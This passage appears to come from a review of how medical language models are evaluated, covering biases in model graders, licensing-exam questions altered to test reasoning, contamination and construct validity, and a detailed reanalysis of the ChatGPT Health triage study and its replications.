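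The most worrying example comes from a German university hospital. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models as graders. The graders caught between 13% and 90% of clinically harmful errors in letters to cancer patients, depending on the model and its instructions. The combination that caught 90% had the lowest agreement with the experts, an AC1 of 0.52, compared with a median of about 0.84. It probably raised many false alarms, but a hospital that chose its grader by agreement alone would have rejected the one that missed the fewest harmful errors.

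Graders can also fail on cases where experts agree. When the graders in the German study used rating scales, their scores matched the spread of the experts' scores least well on items where the experts were unanimous. The measure is stricter on those items, because any score other than the experts' counts as a departure, and the average error was slightly smaller there. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a grader can safely handle every item on which doctors agree.

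### Length, order and family resemblance

Graders can also respond to features that have nothing to do with medical quality. In the global health study, they rated longer answers more favourably. Yan and colleagues saw the same bias when a model gave each answer a single overall score. Its scores correlated with the physicians' at 0.26, about half the correlation for the grader with a list of criteria. A list makes it harder for answers to earn marks through general fluency, but longer answers still have an advantage.

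In paired comparisons, the order of the two texts affects which one a grader chooses. Pakull and colleagues showed graders a discharge summary by a doctor and one by a model, then swapped their positions. The graders reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of pairs. All six graders were more likely to switch towards the model's summary than towards the doctor's.

A grader may also favour its own answers or those of related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench replies by nearly 11 points relative to its usual grading, while Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias must therefore be measured for each grader. Using specific criteria does not guarantee protection from it.

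The three language models that served as MedHELM's jurors were also among the nine models tested. Favouritism can't explain the top of the ranking, since DeepSeek R1 came joint first without a juror from its developer, and Llama 3.3, itself a juror, came eighth. It could still have affected the scores of models in the middle of the ranking.

Gaps in knowledge shared by the grader and the answering model are harder to detect than favouritism. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT grader may miss errors in GPT-written text because both models lack the knowledge to recognise them. Such a grader could treat every company's answers identically and still overlook the same mistake in all of them. A jury of models from several companies helps only if its members miss different errors. In the global health study, no grader recognised any of the demographic bias in the answers, so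 a vote among them could not have revealed it.

### The defence of model graders

Defenders of model grading can point out that clinicians are biased too and can miss errors that a model catches. The human raters in the global health study tended to prefer answers by other humans. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model graders in health care, describes a GPT-4o grader that flagged drugs wrongly listed as asthma treatments after human reviewers had overlooked them. More detailed instructions and examples had cut that grader's average error from 1.20 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 3.

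Some validations compare graders and physicians on more equal terms than MedHELM did. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), the reference standard was the majority view of seven physicians on whether a clinical summary contained particular facts. A jury of ten models agreed with that standard at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The intervals overlap, but this is good evidence that models can do this narrow task about as well as one physician. Checking for a stated fact requires less judgement than deciding whether advice is safe.

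Whether a language model appears to grade better than physicians can depend on which physician score it is compared with. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians marked the same criteria, and their disagreements were adjudicated to produce final answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a macro F1 of 0.82 against the final answers, which was higher than the 0.756 between the two physicians but lower than the physicians' own scores against the final answers, 0.86 and 0.90. The second comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because the final answers came from their marks. A fair test would use a separate panel to set the standard.

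In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for model graders, though they agree that ordinary ones are unreliable. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders on five kinds of clinical reasoning that physicians had already scored. None matched the level of agreement among physicians on all five. On one set of difficult diagnoses, Gemini gave the same score as the physicians 68% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude each did so about 30% of the time.

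They then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases for each task. It matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with one another on three of the five tasks and reproduced the main findings of five published studies, using cases left out of its training. Buckley and colleagues also found no systematic tendency for the three larger models to favour their own answers. They argue that a trained grader preserves the original panel's scoring standard, so researchers can compare new models with physicians from earlier studies. With a few local examples, researchers could also estimate how physicians in another country would have scored a study.

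A grader trained this way also learns the panel's mistakes, so reproducing a study's findings doesn't show that its physicians were right. But the grader can make weaknesses in a test easier to find. PrecepTron scored thousands of answers that GPT-5 gave after seeing only part of a case, which no physician panel would have had time to do. After seeing about 40 words of each case in a set of published hospital cases, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions 42% of the time, but put it first only 12% of the time. Buckley and colleagues suspect that some scoring guides reward good guesses more than clinical reasoning.

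### Better checks

Reporting one agreement figure for a whole benchmark hides several of these problems. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions, proposes validating a grader separately on every criterion, which would reveal a grader that judges clarity well but safety poorly. Borgohain and Mariathas want graders tested on the cases where physicians disagree, since easy cases dominate an overall average. When a grader comes from the same developer as the model being graded, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second grader.

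It also helps to decide in advance how well a grader must perform. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, three senior physicians marked answers to 159 questions. The researchers compared each physician with a standard based on the other two, with a fourth settling any disagreement. They would accept the grader if its macro F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval included their mean. The first condition sets a clear minimum. The second is easier to meet with a small sample, which gives a wider interval. A grader tested on few answers could therefore pass when one with the same score, tested on many, would fail.

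Pakull and colleagues propose checking whether a grader would change the decisions people base on its scores. When they replaced the expert panel with model graders, 57.2% of the ratings moved to a different category and 41.7% of the paired comparisons had a different winner. A hospital choosing between two systems could have both clinicians and the model grader score a sample of its own answers, and see whether it would buy the same system either way.

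## Licensing-exam questions altered to test reasoning

Multiple-choice exams can be graded without a model, but the best models now get almost every question right. In April 2026, o1, a model from 2024, still led Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard (2026) with 96.52%. GPT-5.1 scored 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.37%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum. Results on other exams are similar. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models scored 95.6% to 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's licensing exam.

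Some MedQA questions are flawed, so even a perfect doctor might not score 100%. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) traced the 63 of 1,273 questions that o1 got wrong back to their source websites. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the websites had since corrected them. For example, one question about a baby with a heart murmur now mentions muscle spasms, which point to a genetic disorder. A model that missed only those 26 questions would score 98.0%. There may be more flawed questions, since the audit covered only o1's errors.

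A model that scores 96% can nearly always pick the accepted answer from a short list, given a tidy description of the patient. That takes a lot of medical knowledge. But the score doesn't show whether the model would notice if the right answer were missing from the list, or how well it would perform with a real patient's records.

### Removing the right answer

Suhana Bedi, who also led the work on MedHELM, tested the first of these with colleagues at Stanford. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions of these, with instructions to reason step by step:

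| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The article's text assigns the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently, but the table's figures are consistent with its own counts.)

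Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine was the same in both versions, so a model that reasoned through the questions should have done equally well on both. They take the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, had the smallest drops, which fits this view. All the drops were statistically significant, though DeepSeek-R1's amounted to only six questions.

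The altered questions may require a different judgement from the originals. One MedQA question describes a newborn whose forefoot turns inward but straightens when tickled. The right answer is reassurance, and the other options are a brace and two operations. To answer correctly, a model only has to rank reassurance above the other three. If "none" replaces reassurance, the model has to reject the brace as wrong, not just rank it second.

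Some altered questions no longer have a clear answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about an unborn animal whose correct answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. A single clinician checked the 100 questions and removed about a third, which should have included any like this one. A second clinician might have kept a different set.

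People also find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost fewer points than the students, and the other four models lost more. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, and Bedi and colleagues did not give their altered questions to any doctors or students.

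### A reluctance to choose "none"

The largest repeat on MedQA so far is Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, which used 1,259 of the questions. Besides replacing the right option, they tried removing the options altogether and having the models write their own answers:

| Model | Usual options | No options | Right option replaced by "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 90.1% | 72.4% |
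| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 88.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 83.1% | 41.7% |

Llama's drop of 41 points is close to the 38 that Bedi and colleagues found. Cocchieri and colleagues don't report having a clinician check the altered questions. If a third of those questions still had a defensible answer among the other options, a perfect test-taker would score only about 67%, so the drops for the better models may be exaggerated. Flawed questions probably don't explain Llama's drop, because it scored about the same on the altered questions whether or not a clinician had checked them.

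The scores without options suggest that models do more than recognise the right option when they see it. Llama did just as well without a list. Language models graded the written answers, perhaps too leniently, and the tested models could have remembered the case descriptions. Still, these models could usually produce the right answer without options but failed to reject a list that didn't contain it.

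One likely reason is that models avoid choosing "none". In another test, Cocchieri and colleagues showed models the answer options without the question, and "none" was always correct. Random guessing would have picked it 25% of the time. GPT-5-mini picked it 3.5% of the time, Gemini 0.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 14.5%. Avoiding "none" would rarely hurt a model's score on MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark, because Tam and colleagues found a "none of the above" option in only 2.5% of its questions.

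Training can change this behavior. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with a "none" option. Its score on questions where "none" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. But on questions where "none" was a wrong option, its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. The model seems to have become more likely to choose "none" without getting much better at identifying when it was correct.

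In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, a model that always chose "none" would have scored 100% on the altered questions, so a fair test also has to include questions on which "none" is wrong. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose "none of the above" in four of the 18 cases with no correct diagnosis listed, and a model called Laya chose it in nine. But Laya also chose it in 32 of the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was listed, so its nine correct answers are not evidence of skill.

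A chatbot's reluctance to choose "none" is a narrower fault than being unable to reason, but it is still a weakness in medicine. A doctor who gives the chatbot three possible diagnoses needs to know if the patient probably has a fourth.

It is unclear whether newer models have overcome this weakness. GPT-5-mini lost 22 points, more than the older o3-mini had lost, but it was running at a low reasoning setting and nobody is known to have checked the questions it was given. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the correct option in 2,382 questions from four medical datasets. Most of the 23 models tested had trouble recognising that the right answer was missing, but they had to answer without reasoning first. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat in which the strongest current models reason at length about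 questions that clinicians have checked.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* provides better evidence of a fault specific to models, because it compares them with physicians. Its questions are written so that the habitual answer is wrong. Models including o1 did poorly compared with the physicians, but these models are now old too.

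### Missing images, shuffled options and easier distractors

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the medical images from exam-style questions taken from two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. The small drop on JAMA may reflect the questions more than the model, since a doctor could presumably also answer many of them from the text alone.

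They therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. They also changed the options in several ways. GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Options | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
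| All four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored well above chance on the original options. Its score fell each time Gu and colleagues replaced a wrong option with an irrelevant one, to 24.3% after three replacements and to the level of guessing after all four. The original wrong options must have helped it, either because they hinted at the right answer or because it remembered the set. GPT-4o had the lowest score without the image, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, even though refusing was the safest response.

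With the image, GPT-5 did better when the wrong options were irrelevant, as a person would. Reordering the options made little difference. GPT-5 then answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image and eight more with it. On MedQA, Afolabi (2026) found that the position of the options had minimal effect, and GPT-5-mini's score in *ReMedQA* hardly changed when the right answer was always D.

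A model's accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. Du and colleagues give detailed results for 11 of their better models. Reordering the options changed 4.5% to 16.6% of these models' answers, but accuracy moved by less than 1.5 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Swapping the image had a larger effect. In 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This suggests it sometimes relied on a familiar link between the question and its answer, although Gu and colleagues accept that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

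### Questions a model has already seen

MedQA has been public since 2020, so its questions and answers may be in models' training data. This overlap, called contamination, can raise a model's score without making the model better at medicine. OpenEvidence's cofounder made this complaint about the 2026 comparison of clinical tools.

One way to look for contamination is to hide part of the question. When Cocchieri and colleagues showed three models only the four usual options, they chose the right one 39% to 44% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the models remembered the answers. GPT-5-mini got the newborn's foot question right after reasoning from the options that it was probably about an inward-turning foot, and that such feet usually correct themselves. The model also mentioned "recalling a MedQA USMLE question", but it had been told that it had trained on the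 dataset and should answer from memory.

Researchers can also test for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on questions written before and after its release. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) divides questions from Spain's exam for specialist training into 1,358 from 2018 to 2024 and 194 from 2025. A sharp drop in accuracy on the 2025 questions would suggest memorisation, but the 2025 exam might also be harder than earlier ones. With 194 questions, the 2025 score has a margin of error of around five percentage points.

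Writing new questions prevents memorisation for a while. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated, so models can't have memorised the latest set. Someone still has to check that each new set is sound and about as hard as the last.

### Does the exam stand for clinical ability?

A model could answer new questions perfectly and still do badly with real patients. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmark makers should have to show that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to. Psychologists call this property construct validity. They test a depression questionnaire, for example, by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses. Researchers have similarly compared doctors' licensing-exam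 scores with their later careers. Alaa and colleagues see no reason to assume that an exam designed for people works the same way for language models.

They tried such a check on MedQA, using records from a large academic medical centre. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten patients whose doctors had written that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then tested whether models that got the exam question right also got the matching patients right:

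| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
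| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from the others if every question had ten cases. MedQA scores did not predict how the seven models ranked on the patients, with a rank correlation of about zero. GPT-4 scored 17 points higher than Llama 3 on the exam but 20 points lower on the patients.

Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a correct exam answer is a poor predictor of accuracy on the matching patients, because accuracy on those patients was only slightly higher than on patients overall. But the overall figure includes the same patients, and comparing the last two columns shows a much clearer link for some models. PMY MedLlama gave correct answers for about 45% of patients when it had answered the exam question correctly and about 9% when it had not. GPT-4 showed almost no link. Even after answering the exam question correctly,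 nearly every model was wrong on roughly half or more of the matching patients.

The experiment was meant to show that such checks are possible, and it has several weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer for real patients, and all the models are now old. Two patients on the same drug may be taking it for different reasons. The reference standard was what the doctor had written, which could be wrong.

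Alaa and colleagues think models probably score lower on patients partly because real cases come without a list of options. The *ReMedQA* results make this less convincing, at least for newer models, which lost less than five points on MedQA without the list. Patients' notes may be a bigger obstacle, because they contain many more medical details than exam questions, and many of those details are irrelevant.

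Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only how well the two agree, so that no patient data has to leave the hospital. MedQA would now be a poor candidate for this because the top models score within a point of one another. Their scores could hardly predict which model would do best with patients, even if the exam measured the right ability.

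## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its partial replication

Swapping one option in an exam question can cut a model's score by tens of points, and answer format can matter just as much when a model is asked how soon a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team at the New York hospital system Mount Sinai began testing whether it would send people to hospital in an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* that February, reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the reference standard called for.

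### Sixty vignettes and a one-letter answer

The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and oxygen levels. The team submitted each of these 60 versions to ChatGPT Health 16 times with small changes. The patient was a man or a woman, and either Black or of no stated race. Some prompts mentioned a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, or an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

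The prompt began like a patient's message but ended with exam-style instructions. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and reply with a short explanation, one letter and a confidence level. A meant staying at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. ChatGPT Health had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Both versions of the prompt opened by asking what "these results" might mean, although one contained no results.

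Three physicians on the team set the reference standard. One of them, Ramaswamy, first compiled guidelines for every scenario. Each physician then separately chose a triage level for each vignette, or two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable, and the three settled any differences by consensus. Half of the vignettes had one correct level and half had two.

Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.90. That is very high, though all three physicians were working from the same guidelines. The 95% interval, 0.88 to 0.92, is surprisingly narrow for 60 vignettes, which would normally give about 0.83 to 0.97. It is about what 960 separate vignettes would give, so the calculation may have counted each vignette 16 times.

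### Two scenarios behind the headline

Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their single correct level. They came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The 52% is the error rate on the 64 responses to these four vignettes. After a reviewer questioned how few emergencies there were, the team added four textbook ones and reported them separately. The study's supplement gives the number of under-triaged responses for each:

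| Scenario | With measurements | Symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| **Both original scenarios** | 18 of 32 | 15 of 32 | **33 of 64 (52%)** |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 (0%) |
| **All six scenarios** | 18 of 96 | 15 of 96 | **33 of 192 (17%)** |

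The 52% headline figure averages two very different rates from the original scenarios, 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis, so it depended heavily on which scenarios the team wrote. An ordinary 95% interval for 33 out of 64 runs from about 39% to 64%, but it treats the responses as 64 separate emergencies when they are repeated answers about two.

One reviewer made the same point about the whole study. The added details rarely changed the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the emergency sample was small but argued that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients.

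The pooled 17% depends on the team's choice of two difficult emergencies and four textbook ones, so it isn't a general failure rate either. Four more textbook scenarios without an error would have lowered it to 10%. The textbook responses also date from January 27, more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

Even the result of 0 failures out of 128 is only limited reassurance, because the tests covered just four scenarios. A system that failed on half of all textbook emergencies would still get all four right about one time in 16. If the 128 emergencies had been unrelated, the same result would suggest a failure rate below about 2%.

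The figures for single scenarios support narrower claims. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health would nearly always have answered this prompt by telling this asthma patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It could also recognise at least some emergencies in the same format, so the format did not make it impossible to choose D. Neither the 52% nor the 17% can be used to predict what share of real emergencies it would miss.

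The under-triage rate also depends on which prompts and vignettes are counted. On the plainest prompt for each vignette, without the reassuring friend or the obstacle to care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four original emergency vignettes, or 25%. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) used the plain prompts for all 78 vignettes, including the later ones and the non-emergencies, and found that ChatGPT Health was 84.6% accurate and under-triaged 5.1%. The 5.1% is not comparable with the 52%, because most of the 78 patients did not need an ambulance.

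The publicity emphasized the 52% figure most. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), said that the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly but under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies. That figure is correct only if the four textbook emergencies are excluded. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, treated the result as general. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he asked whether the model's training had covered uncommon but dangerous conditions well enough. But ChatGPT Health triaged meningitis and aortic dissection correctly every time, and most of its errors involved asthma, which is common.

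The study's other widely reported finding, about a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, is also based on a few scenarios. The team tested the banner with 14 vignettes from seven scenarios. It never appeared for ten of the vignettes, which is good evidence that it was unreliable. Mount Sinai also quoted the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had thought of a method and in 23 of 96 when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method. All of the appearances in each group came from one of its three scenarios. In the one scenario with only passive thoughts, probably the least dangerous, the banner appeared in 2 of 32 responses.

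### One correct level or two

ChatGPT Health did far better on urgent cases when two levels counted as correct. The physicians accepted either C or D for 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and a suspected blood clot in the leg. ChatGPT Health gave one of those answers in 382 of 384 responses (99.5%).

That doesn't show that it can tell an urgent case from an emergency. A system that answered C to everything would score 100% on these 24 vignettes and miss every emergency in the others. The rule also hides changes between the two levels. Across vignettes with two acceptable levels, mentioning a friend or relative who played down the symptoms raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of these changes had no effect on accuracy. Of the 40 changes with and without this mention, only 21 were towards less urgent care.

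The rule affects the headline under-triage rate just as much, because all 33 under-triaged responses recommended C. If the physicians had accepted either C or D for asthma, the under-triage rate for the remaining emergency, ketoacidosis, would have been 16%. If they had also accepted either answer for ketoacidosis, none of the 64 responses would have counted as an error.

The decision to accept only D for the asthma case is open to question. The patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler have brought only partial relief. In the version with measurements, oxygen is low, breathing out is slow and carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which Ramaswamy and colleagues read as signs that respiratory failure is close. ChatGPT Health often treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The symptoms-only version also accepts only D, but it omits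 the measurements, which were the strongest evidence for that answer. A physician who later reviewed the vignettes did not agree that D was the only acceptable answer for this patient.

Reporting both scores would let readers see how much the result depends on the scoring rule. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which compares newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems, reports both. ChatGPT-5.5 gave exactly the reference triage level in 77.3% of its responses. The figure was 88.7% when responses giving another level fixed in advance as acceptable were also counted.

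### Letting the models answer in sentences

One of the journal's reviewers asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to let ChatGPT Health answer freely and then match its advice to the four triage levels. They kept the single-letter answer format, saying it made the results reproducible and left less room for subjective interpretation. They also acknowledged that they had not tested any other wording of the prompt.

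In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera posted a partial replication that tested other formats. They later expanded it into *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The first experiment used 17 scenarios of their own and five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered two patient-style versions of every scenario, five times under exam-style rules and five times without them. Across 850 responses in each condition, accuracy was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without.

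They then took one asthma scenario and had each model answer it 25 times in each format. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care:

| Model | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 (0%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 |

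In a smaller test on asthma and ketoacidosis, the other restrictions made much less difference. GPT-5.2 got five out of ten right whether or not the prompt discouraged clarifying questions, limited the length or told it to use only the message. With free text it got all ten right.

This is good evidence that asking for a letter can make a model fail a case it would otherwise pass, but it comes from one scenario. The failures also depended on how the patient was described. When a shorter patient-style message left out the measurements, all five models recommended emergency care every time, even when they had to answer with a letter.

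The asthma result also doesn't explain the overall gain from 63.6% to 70.1%. About four-fifths of that gain came from the two Claude models, which handled the asthma case correctly when answering with a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed all 25 asthma trials in that format, gained nothing overall. The version without exam-style rules also dropped a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), so the answer format may not have caused the gain.

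The first experiment had other weaknesses. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction, and two model graders, which can make mistakes, turned the free-text answers into triage levels. The team did not test ChatGPT Health itself or include real users, who might have left out important details.

The team gave two models the exact Mount Sinai symptoms-only prompts for asthma and ketoacidosis, each in all 16 variants, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 16. The pattern was reversed in the team's own asthma scenario, where GPT-5.2 had failed when required to answer with a letter and Claude had passed. When the team rewrote the Mount Sinai asthma prompt as an ordinary question, GPT-5.2's advice dropped to one level below emergency care.

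### The original vignettes and the opposite result

The October 2026 version of the paper adds a larger experiment with all 60 original vignettes and six models. The team rewrote each vignette as a message that a patient might send, keeping the facts the same. Overall accuracy was as follows:

| Wording | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

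This time free text did worse than a forced letter, and the difference was clearest with the patient-style messages. The contrast was greater still on the four vignettes behind the 52%. The next table shows how often the models under-triaged them:

| Wording | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The 50% in the last cell is close to the original headline figure, but the answers were more cautious than a reader might assume from that number alone. Every answer that counted as under-triage received a C. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them.

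The four-level scale has no level for "be seen today", which falls between C (within 24–48 hours) and D (the emergency room now). When the models had to pick a letter for this vignette, they always chose D. When the models answered in sentences, the graders often chose C because they had been instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it.

The graders did not always round the same way. With the original wording and free text, the first grader's marks imply under-triage in 11 of 24 answers (46%) and the second's in 6 of 24 (25%). The published 35.4% is the average of the two. This supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' argument that a letter leaves less room for interpretation. But the model still has to interpret the scale when it picks the letter, and nobody can see how it does so.

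Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their first experiment does not support a general claim that natural conversation restores accurate triage. The original title attributed triage failures to the evaluation format, "not model capability". The new title says "not only model capability", which describes the evidence better. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the experiment can't separate a change in their advice from a change in its score. A further test could separate them by letting a model answer in sentences and then asking it, in the same conversation, to choose a letter. Clinicians could assign a letter to the same sentences for comparison.

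The emergency comparison still relies on the four vignettes from the two original scenarios, although six models answered them. The main significance tests also did not account for the pairing of the vignettes, so they may overstate the certainty of the small differences in overall accuracy.

Jialei Sheng, a physician on the team, checked a sample of the answers that included many difficult ones. Sheng rated the advice safe in 20 of 23 responses. On the 15 most contested cases, the triage level Sheng chose fell within the Mount Sinai reference standard less than half the time. This is only one physician's opinion on cases selected for being difficult, but it makes the kappa of 0.90 less persuasive, because three physicians who share a set of guidelines can agree almost perfectly with each other and still differ from a fourth.

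The format also affects other models in different directions. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to three small models whose internal workings researchers can examine. On the patient-style messages, free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 17 points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10 and Qwen3-8B's by 7, though the Qwen3-8B difference could easily be due to chance.

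A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity as they read the vignette could pick out the emergencies almost perfectly in both formats, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. The models seem to have detected the urgency in both formats, so the difference between formats probably arose when the models turned that information into an answer. This is uncertain despite the high AUC, because a classifier can find information that a model doesn't use.

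Even small changes to the format can affect accuracy. Marimuthu and colleagues tested four small models with the original prompt and with a stricter one that limited their reasoning to two or three sentences. Under the stricter prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 15.4 points and DeepSeek-R1 7B's fell by 20.5, so Mistral's lead over DeepSeek grew from 9 points to about 45.

### ChatGPT Health itself

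The answer format can't explain everything in the Mount Sinai results. On the symptoms-only asthma prompt, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in one of 16 variants, while GPT-5.2 did so in all 16 with the same wording and answer format. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of gpt-5-mini, a smaller model. The gap must come from the model or from how OpenAI had set up the product.

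The six models in the October experiment also usually failed this vignette, recommending emergency care in only 4 of 12 responses to the exact prompt. The ketoacidosis vignette with blood test results is stronger evidence against ChatGPT Health. The six models chose D all 12 times, but ChatGPT Health recommended waiting up to 48 hours in 5 of 16 responses, even though it recognised the condition in its explanations.

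An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model. Few people do ask for a letter and a confidence percentage, but that doesn't show the tool is safer in ordinary use. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues said they expected real performance to be no better, because real messages are less complete and less organised than their vignettes.

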